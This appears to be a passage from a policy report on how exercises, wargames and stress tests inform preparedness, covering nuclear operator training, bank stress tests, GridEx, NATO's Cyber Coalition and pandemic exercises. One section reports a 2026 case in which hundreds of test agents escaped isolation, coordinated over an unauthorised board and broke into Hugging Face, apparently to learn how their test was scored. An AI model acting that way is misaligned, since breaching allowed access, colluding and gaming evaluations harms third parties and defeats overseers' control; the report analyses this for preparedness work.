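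An infrastructure exercise could use the same method. One set of teams would learn within minutes that the AI caused the fault, and the other would not be told the cause. Suppose each set had 50 teams, and 60% of the first set and 40% of the second ordered a targeted shutdown. The difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19 points. With only four teams in each set, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if all four teams in one set ordered the shutdown and none in the other did. Running 50 teams in each set is practical if the game is short, players are easy to recruit and the organisers keep the script the same throughout.

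Rubel points out that in games used to study how commanders communicate, the ships are simulated but the messages, misunderstandings and delays are real, so analysts can treat them much like experimental data. An exercise can also measure how long a dispatcher takes to reach the person with the authority to disconnect an AI, provided the dispatcher uses a real telephone and the person doesn't know about the exercise.

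Neither repetition nor random assignment shows that players behave as leaders would. In the social science terms Perla borrows, a game has internal validity if the change in the scenario caused the change in decisions, and external validity only if the result also holds outside the game. Researchers cannot check external validity against a real nuclear crisis, because they have none to study.

### Adding probabilities to scenarios

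The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for long studies of how accurately experts forecast political events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future. The scenarios opened the experts' minds to more possibilities but made their forecasts less coherent. Afterwards, they rated many of these futures as more likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

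In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenario writers describe several different futures and look for early events that would indicate which one is approaching. They turn these events into precise questions with deadlines, and forecasters give each a probability. As answers come in, officials can see which scenario is becoming more likely.

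The questions have to be much more precise than most public warnings about AI. For example, Axios reported insiders' forecast of a major event within six to twelve months, which nobody can score without knowing what counts as "major". A usable question would be "Will a regulator report, before the end of 2027, that a command issued by an AI cut off at least 10,000 electricity customers?"

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. After a few dozen questions, officials can see whose forecasts deserve attention.

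An early sign is useful only if it is more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that utilities will come to let AI agents switch equipment without approval. If that is going to happen, there is a 60% chance that regulators will receive a certain type of application by next summer. If it is not, the chance is 20%. Receiving the application would then raise the officials' estimate from 10% to 25%. An exercise organiser could choose injects (the events introduced during play) in this way, and would then have a list of real events to watch for after the exercise.

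Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but not on a disaster that may happen once in a century. Forecasting can still show whether the conditions for such a disaster are developing.

### Robot Insurgency and the events of 2026

RAND set the first turn of Robot Insurgency in late 2025 to early 2026, and nothing like the scripted attack happened in that period. RAND had not forecast the attack, and a script can be good preparation even if its events never happen.

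A case with some similarities occurred in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Autonomous AI agents acting together | About 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another |
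| Time until someone identified them | About a week | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to understand how the test was scored, according to METR |
| Target | Vehicles, robots, water and power controls | A software company |
| Control | The agents have spread worldwide | OpenAI moved to contain them |

The most striking match is the coordination between agents, which according to METR exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Players in Robot Insurgency had asked how anyone would recognise such an attack, and in this case the developer traced it to its own agents. Investigators could also study the agents' reasoning, which was impossible in the exercise because its agents were silent. If this is typical, the script made it too hard to find out what agents want. One case is weak evidence for that, especially since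 the agents belonged to a company that kept records and cooperated.

Matches between an exercise and real incidents are weak evidence that the exercise predicted them. Suppose a script has five independent features, each with a 30% chance of appearing in some real incident. The chance that at least one appears is 83%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.2%. A detailed script will therefore usually be right about something, even though it is nearly always wrong as a whole. A fair test would require RAND to say in advance which features matter, and to count the incidents that resemble none of its scripts.

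The agents attacked Hugging Face from outside and were not running anything for it. The case is evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their developer did not intend, which a utility should consider before it installs several of them. It does not help predict how often an AI running a grid would fail, or whether the staff could take over.

Vivid events can also distort people's sense of how often things fail. In autumn 2026 the United States had a series of prominent technology outages, including a nationwide halt to flight departures and problems at banks and Microsoft. Rob Karas of CISA told a conference on 18 November that his team had compared the recent number of network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found that outages "were up a little bit" but not significantly, MeriTalk reports.

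Karas gave no figures and did not attribute the outages to AI. His comparison is still a useful check on the impression that everything was suddenly breaking. An exercise organiser writing a script that week might well have assumed a much higher failure rate than the count supports. But a count gives every outage equal weight. If a normal week has 100 small outages and a bad week has 102 small outages plus two that ground every aircraft, the number rises by 4% while the damage may be several times greater. To estimate how often AI-run systems fail and how much harm each failure does, analysts would need the cause of every outage and the number of people affected, as well as the total.

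## Standing exercise programmes in nuclear power, banking and electricity

A simulation that predicts badly can still change what an organisation does if a regulator attaches consequences to the result. American reactor operators who fail a simulated accident can't return to the controls until they pass, and large American banks may have to hold more capital depending on their results in a simulated recession. The North American power industry also has a large exercise, GridEx, but participants can't fail it.

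### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed the command sent to the valve, not its actual position.

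Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators then saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. They concluded that the reactor held too much water and sharply reduced the flow from the pumps. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. Misleading instrument readings had led the staff to restrain an automatic system that was working properly, which is a false override in the terms of the override formula.

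President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It reported in October 1979 and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. More than 100 alarms had sounded early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some indicators that could have revealed the leak were on the back of the control panel. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also concluded that management was a greater weakness in reactor safety than hardware.

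The Kemeny commission's findings on training are the most useful for simulation designers. The operators had practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but it could not show the water level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell, which is what they saw on the morning of the accident. Their training met the federal standard, and they had scored above the national average in their licensing exams.

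Its designers could have known about this combination, because it had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote warnings about the incident, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

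### How a nuclear crew fails

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island persuaded the NRC to change its rules, which no exercise had done. Simulation then supplied much of the content of the new rules. The NRC tightened its requirements for emergency planning in 1980. Congress told it in 1982 to regulate simulator training, and the main simulator rule took effect in 1987.

Operators now train and take tests on a simulator that normally copies their own plant's control room and lets them use the plant's real procedures. They take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. The utility's training staff usually write these tests, and NRC inspectors check them. Examiners decide beforehand which tasks are critical in a scenario, such as restoring cooling before the core reaches a certain temperature. An operator who fails must retrain and pass another test before returning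 to licensed duties.

Each plant must also rehearse its emergency plan every two years, with the surrounding states and counties taking part. The utility writes the scenario and sends it to the NRC at least 60 days in advance. Over eight years, the scenarios must vary and include an armed attack and a case with little or no release of radioactivity. Without such a case, staff could come to expect a release in every exercise and recommend evacuation out of habit.

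NRC inspectors assess the plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the authorities outside it. A mistake in the exercise does not by itself count as failure. The utility has to hold a critique afterwards, and the inspectors check whether it found its own weaknesses. Missing a serious weakness can be a worse result for the utility than the mistake itself, which gives its staff a reason to be honest about what went wrong.

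The NRC also publishes how often staff at each plant classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time, as a percentage over two years of drills, exercises and real events. A plant that scores below 90% can expect more inspection. This would happen if, for example, staff got only 44 of 50 such tasks right, a score of 88%.

If the exercise leaves the NRC unable to conclude that the plan would protect the public, the plant must hold a remedial exercise. If a serious gap in preparedness persists for four months, the NRC may consider shutting the reactor down. This rarely comes up, because utilities have strong reasons to repeat a failed exercise quickly. Details of these rules may have changed since 2025, because an executive order in May of that year told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

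The average American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Simulators probably contributed, but utilities also changed their equipment, maintenance and management after the Three Mile Island accident, and no one can separate the effects. There is much better evidence that plants do what the training rules require. They bought simulators, crews train on them every few weeks, and people who fail stop operating reactors until they pass.

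### The bank stress test of 2009

In early 2009, investors did not know which large American banks could survive the recession. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and other regulators tested the 19 largest, each with more than $100 billion in assets, against a scenario the regulators had written. In its more adverse version, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010.

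The banks estimated their losses for each type of loan, and the regulators checked the estimates against ranges of their own. They then compared the losses with each bank's income and capital. A hypothetical bank shows how the calculation works:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Common capital at the start | $60 billion |
| Income before losses, over two years | + $40 billion |
| Losses in the scenario | − $70 billion |
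| Common capital left | $30 billion |
| Capital required: 4% of $1,000 billion in risk-weighted assets | $40 billion |
| Shortfall | $10 billion |

Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. The real test projected that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the 1930s. Income and reserves would cover about $363 billion of this. Ten banks needed a total of $185 billion more capital, measured from the end of 2008. In May, after counting what these banks had raised or earned since then, the regulators told them to raise the remaining $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion from Bank of America.

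The ten banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to provide it if investors would not. All but GMAC, which mainly financed cars, managed without new money from the Treasury. In a crisis, the Treasury's promise probably mattered as much as the calculations, because without it a published shortfall could have started a run on the bank.

The test also gave investors new information. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined share prices in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010) and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but were surprised by the size of the shortfalls.

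The scenario had mixed results as a forecast. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% in the adverse version, and 9.6% in 2010, well below the adverse version's figure for that year. The regulators wanted banks to hold enough capital for a bad recession, which requires a sufficiently severe scenario but not an accurate one, and they had not claimed to predict the recession.

### A yearly requirement

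In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, made the test annual. For some years the Federal Reserve could also reject a bank's plans for dividends. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's because of weaknesses in the bank's planning, even though Citigroup had enough capital on paper.

Since 2020 the result has instead fed into a "stress capital buffer", and no bank fails outright. Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) explains that larger projected losses mean a larger buffer. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in the test and its planned dividends for a year equal 0.5 points. Its buffer is 4 points, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of 8.5%, or more if it is one of the large global banks. Below that level, limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically.

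#### Learning the test

A bank that knows the regulator's model can choose assets that are riskier than the model assumes. If the model assumes a 5% loss on each of two types of loan, but one type would actually lose 9% and pays more interest, the bank has a reason to buy that type, which increases its real risk without raising its measured losses.

The best-known failure of a published model involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that financed much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator had published the details of its stress test in a regulation. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take control of them in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had never updated the model's parameters and that it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The case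 is strong evidence against a test that is published and never updated, but weaker evidence that the companies deliberately exploited the model, since an outdated model would have missed the danger anyway.

The Federal Reserve used to answer the objection by keeping the details of its models private and changing the scenario every year. Banks complained that a secret model determined how much capital they needed, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. Their complaint gained some support in 2025, when the Federal Reserve said that the fall in capital at the 22 banks tested was small partly because of "unintended volatility" in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 Stress Test Shows Banks Well Positioned to Withstand Severe Recession* (2025).

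In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and invite comments on them and on the scenarios. It argues that outsiders could then find errors, and that a new scenario each year would still leave banks something they can't prepare for. Michael Barr, a governor who had earlier led its supervision of banks, voted against the proposal and warned that it would make the test easier to game. The Fannie Mae case suggests that the test's usefulness will depend heavily on whether the Federal Reserve keeps revising the models after publishing them, even though every revision will cost some bank money and require another round of comments.

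#### The test of 2026

The Federal Reserve's 2026 bank stress test assumed a global recession with 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property values, according to Barchart's *Federal Reserve to Release 2026 Bank Stress Test Results on June 24* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the banks would lose more than $708 billion, but that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points and all 32 would stay above the minimum.

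American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* calls this scenario more severe than the one before, but the fall was smaller than the 1.8 points of 2025. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to higher interest rates in the scenario, which offset growing losses on loans, and not to any improvement in the loans themselves. If that is right, the Federal Reserve could have produced a noticeably worse result by combining the same recession with lower rates. The two years are also hard to compare because the number of banks differed.

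This time the results were published but had no effect on capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that reflect the public comments, according to the Fed's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The models stayed largely the same while the Fed collected comments.

### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada, has held the GridEx exercise every two years since 2011 through its information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. The eighth edition took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise for executives and officials the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025).

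E-ISAC supplies a master scenario and a list of injects (scripted events), which each utility's planners adapt to their own network. In the 2025 scenario, a hostile state mounted coordinated attacks. Utility Dive reports that in one part, drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. Simulating a fault in an AI that runs part of the grid would require a different scenario.

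Participation in GridEx is voluntary, and a utility that performs badly faces no penalty. However, the exercise can count as a test required by binding rules, as Graham (2025), head of security at a cooperative in North Dakota, explains in *GridEx VIII*. One NERC standard requires certain utilities to test their plans for responding to cyber incidents at least every 15 months, and another sets an interval of 36 months. A utility complies by testing its plan, even if it performs terribly, although the 15-month standard also requires it to record the lessons and update the plan.

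E-ISAC now offers small utilities "GridEx-in-a-Box", which contains two short scenarios and ready-made injects. Planners can use only the injects that fit their systems. This makes it practical for a small staff to hold an exercise, but it also lets a utility skip the inject it would handle worst.

#### Advice that comes back

NERC published its findings on 2 March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises three recommendations:

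- Military bases should work out with utilities how much reliable power they need and what threatens it.
- Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across whole regions, should improve their communication with the council through which utility executives deal with the government.
- The American and Canadian governments should identify technology that utilities may legally use against drones, and clarify what support they would provide.

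Participants in the third GridEx, in 2015, had already called communication the most important factor in an emergency, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NERC GridEx III security exercise shows considerable improvement*. The executives' recommendations after the seventh, in 2023, included ways to keep voice and data links working and better coordination between governments and industry, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

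Organisations may have acted on the earlier advice despite the repetition, because "communication" covers almost anything that can go wrong between two organisations. The 2026 advice also names a specific link, which is an improvement on 2015. But the summaries don't show whether a problem has returned, persisted or newly arisen under the same heading. Reporting in each edition how long it took to reach a given organisation would settle that.

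Some advice did lead to visible changes. The US Department of Energy now holds a month-long drill in which organisations test whether they can reach a partner through their backup communications. Its *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) traces the drill to lessons from GridEx and another exercise, Clear Path. According to E-ISAC's chief executive in SecurityWeek (2025), participation in GridEx by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70% in 2025 and more Canadian organisations joined, as earlier reports had recommended.

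In these cases the organisation that acted could use its own staff and money. The drone problem is harder, because American law treats a drone like any other aircraft and utilities risk penalties for bringing one down. NERC told Utility Dive that utilities can engage a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Congress did extend state and local police powers over drones in a defence law signed in December 2025, a month after the exercise. NERC's report can't have caused this, because it came out more than two months after the signing.

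GridEx will next run in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026), and the same recommendations can be checked then. Liberty Eclipse, the Department of Energy's exercise on a test grid, is more hands-on but trains far fewer crews.

### Cyber Coalition 2026

NATO's Cyber Coalition has a similar structure on an international scale. It has taken place every year since 2008, most recently from 27 November to 4 December 2026, with its control centre in Tallinn. Reported attendance ranges from 1,300 in Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) to more than 2,000 in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026).

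Earlier editions of NATO's cyber exercise were mostly set in invented countries. This time teams defended digital versions of their own countries against attacks intended to cut off energy and disrupt aviation and railways, according to UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance's history in Estonia* (2026). The Irish Times (2026) describes a map in the control centre on which a country's dot turned red when NATO's hackers had crippled its virtual grid. One of Ireland's two teams stayed green throughout, and the other lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes.

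A dot that turns red is a clearer result than most exercises produce, because it depends on the simulated equipment and participants can't argue it away. The length of an outage could also be compared from year to year. However, NATO planners write only broad storylines, which each country adapts. The Irish team chose to defend its energy sector because the national electricity company had sent 18 people, its largest contingent so far. Choosing a scenario to suit the participants is sensible for training, but a country that does so may keep avoiding its weakest sector.

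The exercise's director told La Nouvelle Tribune that the aim was to test procedures and find gaps. Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told The Irish Times that "we don't use AI within the exercise" at the moment. Because human attackers set the pace, the Irish team's quick recovery is only weak evidence of how it would cope with automated attackers, and no evidence of how it would cope if the grid's own AI failed.

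### What goes with change

| Programme | Scenario writer | Frequency | Consequence of a bad result | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operator test | Utility, checked by the NRC | Yearly | Operator leaves licensed duties until retrained | Inspection reports |
| Nuclear emergency exercise | Utility, reviewed by the NRC | Every two years | More inspection, a repeat exercise, in the extreme a shutdown | Reports and scores for each plant |
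| Bank stress test | Federal Reserve | Yearly | Larger capital buffer (suspended in 2026) | Results for each bank |
| GridEx | E-ISAC, adapted by each utility | Every two years | None | General findings |
| Cyber Coalition | NATO, adapted by each country | Yearly | None | Press accounts |

Exercises produce the clearest changes when a bad result has consequences for those tested. The ten banks had to raise $74.6 billion, and a reactor operator who fails loses the right to work at the controls. Repeating an exercise without such consequences seems to change much less, since GridEx participants were still recommending better communication after eight editions.

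An independent scenario writer seems to matter less than an independent judge. Nuclear utilities write their own scenarios, but the exercises still hold them to account because inspectors see the script in advance and judge the performance. The Federal Reserve is fully independent of the banks, yet its choice of interest rates for the scenario may have decided the 2026 result. In both the nuclear and banking programmes, someone other than the participant decides whether the result is good enough, whereas in GridEx the utility judges itself.

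Publishing each participant's results lets outsiders put pressure on the weak ones, as investors did with the banks. Publishing them is harder in electricity, because a list of the utilities that coped worst with a simulated attack would help real attackers. A regulator could see each utility's results in confidence and publish only the overall numbers.

This evidence comes from only three industries, which differ in many other ways. The nuclear and banking rules also followed disasters, which might have forced much of the change without any simulation, while GridEx did not follow a comparable disaster. A regulator who imposed the same penalties on an industry that had never had a disaster like Three Mile Island might get less change and more resistance, which would be a problem for proposals to put similar duties on companies that let AI run essential services.

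In 2026 the banks' test kept the same examiner, nearly the same models and the publication of results, but it no longer affected their capital buffers. If the banks take more risk before the buffers change again than they did in earlier years, that would be evidence that the test's effect on capital had been restraining them. The evidence would be imperfect, because the banks know that the test will affect their buffers again in 2027 and may already be preparing for it.

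## One-off exercises on war, cyberattack, pandemic and flood, and what governments did next

Reactor operators and banks take the same kind of test every year, so regulators can see whether they have improved. Governments also run large one-off exercises, on subjects such as nuclear war or a flooded city, and often nobody checks what they led to. Participants can still easily claim that such an exercise changed policy, because governments change their policies constantly and some changes will resemble the exercise's advice by chance.

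### A test for policy influence

Judging fairly whether an exercise influenced policy requires knowing what it found, what changed afterwards, whether documents connect the two, and what else could explain the change. Other explanations limit how much credit the exercise can get. If there was an 80% chance that a government would have bought a vaccine without any exercise, the exercise can't have raised that chance by more than 20 percentage points, even if the purchase matches its advice exactly.

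This figure is always a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the exercise. Dates help narrow it. A policy that began before the exercise needs another explanation, and one that began only after a real attack may need one too. Documents are less conclusive than they look, because officials who already want a bigger budget have good reason to cite an exercise that supports it.

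### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the American military tested how it would respond to an attack on its computers. According to declassified slides in the National Security Archive's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, this was its first large-scale exercise of this kind. A red team from the National Security Agency had to work without inside information. It studied its targets electronically, broke into computers at the US Pacific Command and simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone systems in nine cities. The attackers were people outside the infrastructure, and no automated controller failed.

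The exercise revealed significant weaknesses in the military's systems and a poor response to a coordinated attack on the country's infrastructure. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes a report by Major General Michael Byron, who also found it hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the United States.

In December 1998 the Department of Defense created a joint task force to defend its networks, which later became Cyber Command. The link between the exercise and official decisions is unusually well documented. The organisers' follow-up list, in the National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, includes a briefing for a presidential commission on critical infrastructure on 26 June and one for the Defense Secretary on 3 July, less than three weeks after the exercise ended. Hack Curio's *They Now Know That the Horse Is Out of the Barn* says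 the commission cited the exercise in its report, which led to an intrusion detection system for the whole government.

The rival explanation is a real attack in February 1998, when intruders entered the Defense Department's networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers from California and a young Israeli. The case, which investigators called Solar Sunrise, posed the problem that Byron had described.

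Historians of the task force weigh the two events differently. One National Security Archive page describes the task force as a response to the exercise, while the archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) names both the exercise and Solar Sunrise as wake-up calls. According to Hack Curio, only real intrusions persuaded other defence officials to accept central control of network security.

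The dates best fit this shared explanation. The task force came 18 months after the exercise but only ten months after Solar Sunrise, so the exercise alone was probably not enough. It had shown officials the problem and given them a group of supporters, who were ready when the real intrusion made the subject urgent. Among those supporters, the head of the red team requested the release of the exercise's records, and the task force's first commander has joined the effort to publicise the exercise. Both know the events at first hand, but they also have an interest in the exercise being seen as important.

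### Proud Prophet

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 for the United States to prepare to fight a long nuclear war if it had to. In May, President Reagan signed a directive that called for the ability to sustain such a war.

In June 1983 the Pentagon held Proud Prophet, a secret wargame about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Paul Bracken took part and described it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). By his account, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly made the American decisions themselves and followed the country's actual strategies. In the game, limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the Soviet side to stop led to an all-out exchange that killed half a billion people. Bracken believes the result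 ended the Reagan administration's interest in limited nuclear war and in the early use of nuclear weapons.

The strongest point in favour of this claim is that Weinberger himself played. If he saw his own strategy fail, he would not have needed a report to convince him. Reagan's public language about the Soviet Union also became more conciliatory in January 1984, seven months after the game.

But Reagan had used some of that language before Proud Prophet, when he said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He signed the directive on protracted nuclear conflict a month later, so his speeches are a poor guide to what the military was planning. A 1981 directive that told the military to prepare to prevail in a protracted nuclear war remained in force until President Clinton replaced it in November 1997, 14 years after the exercise.

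Reagan had other reasons to worry in 1983. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. The Week reports that, on the available evidence, the Soviet leadership panicked and thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Jones, Blanton and Harper quote Reagan's reaction as "Really scary" in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. Historians also disagree about whether Able Archer changed American policy.

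Proud Prophet may well have changed Weinberger's mind, but the formal guidance doesn't show that it changed the nuclear plans. The game can still be instructive, and War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends that people who work on China's nuclear forces study it.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise with the disputed infection rate, took place on 22 and 23 June 2001. The players acted out three National Security Council meetings set over 14 days, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that by the 13th day in the scenario, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine was running out.

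The most specific finding was that the country had too little vaccine. Congress heard this before any real attack. *Terrorism* (Cole, 2001), in a note dated 14 August 2001, reports that former senator Sam Nunn had told a House hearing that the stockpile of 12 million doses lasted 12 days in the exercise. On 28 November the government ordered 155 million doses, which with its other supplies would be enough for every American.

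The White House's documented interest in the exercise began only after the attacks of 11 September. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, reports that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes soon afterwards and asked for a briefing. In October, letters containing anthrax began to reach media companies and politicians. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes how bioterrorism, until then a subject for a few specialists, was suddenly in the news all the time.

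The government had also ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine in September 2000, before the exercise, so Dark Winter can at most explain why it wanted so many more. The attacks of autumn 2001 would probably have led to a larger order anyway. They don't fully explain why the government chose smallpox, since anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and a smallpox vaccine doesn't protect against it. Dark Winter had given officials a vivid example of a contagious attack, but intelligence about possible secret stocks of the virus was also a reason to buy the vaccine, so even this smaller effect is uncertain.

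Influence on policy can also be harmful if the exercise was wrong. Perla and McGrady find it disturbing that other exercises applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to other biological agents. They also describe an earlier wargame on biological terrorism, which the White House held in March 1998. After a cabinet meeting in April, President Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The wargame may have prompted the request, but Clinton had also been reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack. Two journalists who investigated the episode concluded that the novel had affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources.

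### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing its response to an influenza pandemic. More than 950 representatives of government departments, health services, local partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, which centred on four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

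The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand fast enough, and officials relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what happened next:

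| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Ministers discuss pandemic influenza but not the exercise's main conclusion. Their committee never meets again. |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in response to Cygnus. |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the work lacks resources. |
| April 2018 | Ministers report that more remains to be done, after the original deadline of early 2018. |
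| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board doesn't meet. |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, as Covid-19 spreads. |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete. |

The government founded a board specifically to carry out the exercise's lessons, so no other exercise discussed here has a clearer documentary link to government action. The board drafted a law that the government drew on for its emergency legislation in March 2020, and it did some of the planning for excess deaths, but it didn't finish the plans for expanding health and social care. A board can even do harm if ministers mistake its existence for progress. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

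Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that this caused delay but concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The warning about resources in August 2017 supports that conclusion, as it came more than a year before the board stopped meeting. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy in the pandemic and had learned more about medical supply chains. Those benefits were real, but they could not increase the number of places in care homes.

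#### What Cygnus could not have taught

The inquiry believes that Britain would have been far better prepared for Covid-19 if the government had acted on its past exercises. This is very plausible for hospitals and care homes, because almost any severe respiratory disease would have overloaded them. It is less clear for the first weeks of the pandemic. The Cygnus scenario began after its virus had spread widely, so participants could not practise stopping it. No British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

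Ministers came close to filling this gap at the February 2017 meeting, where they agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, look at pandemics with different characteristics and examine more radical ways to control transmission. The board's work plan of April 2017 included none of these. Anyone who compared the plan with the record of the meeting could have noticed the omission.

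Few people outside central government could do so. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, through legal proceedings brought by another body. In 2022 it learned of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus disease MERS. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

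### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a similar exercise much closer to the pandemic, from 13 to 16 August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to a simulated outbreak of a new strain of bird flu that spread between people. HuffPost reports that the outbreak in the scenario began in China and that 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

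HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identifies gaps that became widely known a few months later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. An influenza pandemic didn't count as a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster relief law, so money from FEMA's disaster relief fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country also couldn't make enough masks, needles or syringes, and other countries would compete for the same imports.

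During the exercise, three of the 12 states indicated that they didn't understand how the government would distribute vaccine and emergency stocks. At the debriefing afterwards, nearly all 12 said they didn't understand it. Some may have been agreeing with their colleagues, but an organiser who counted only the complaints made during the exercise would have thought a national problem was limited to a few states.

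HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Timing explains part of this, because five months is too little time to build a mask industry. The covering letter of the after-action report is dated 9 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 in January 2020.

Deciding who is in charge takes much less time, and the government had known about that problem for years. HHS designed Crimson Contagion because the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown the need to prepare for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. In March 2020, about six weeks after the first case, Congress approved $8.3 billion. President Trump then declared an emergency under the Stafford Act, and FEMA took over much of the coordination. The exercise had correctly identified the problems of money and authority, but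 officials had to improvise solutions during the pandemic.

### Hurricane Pam

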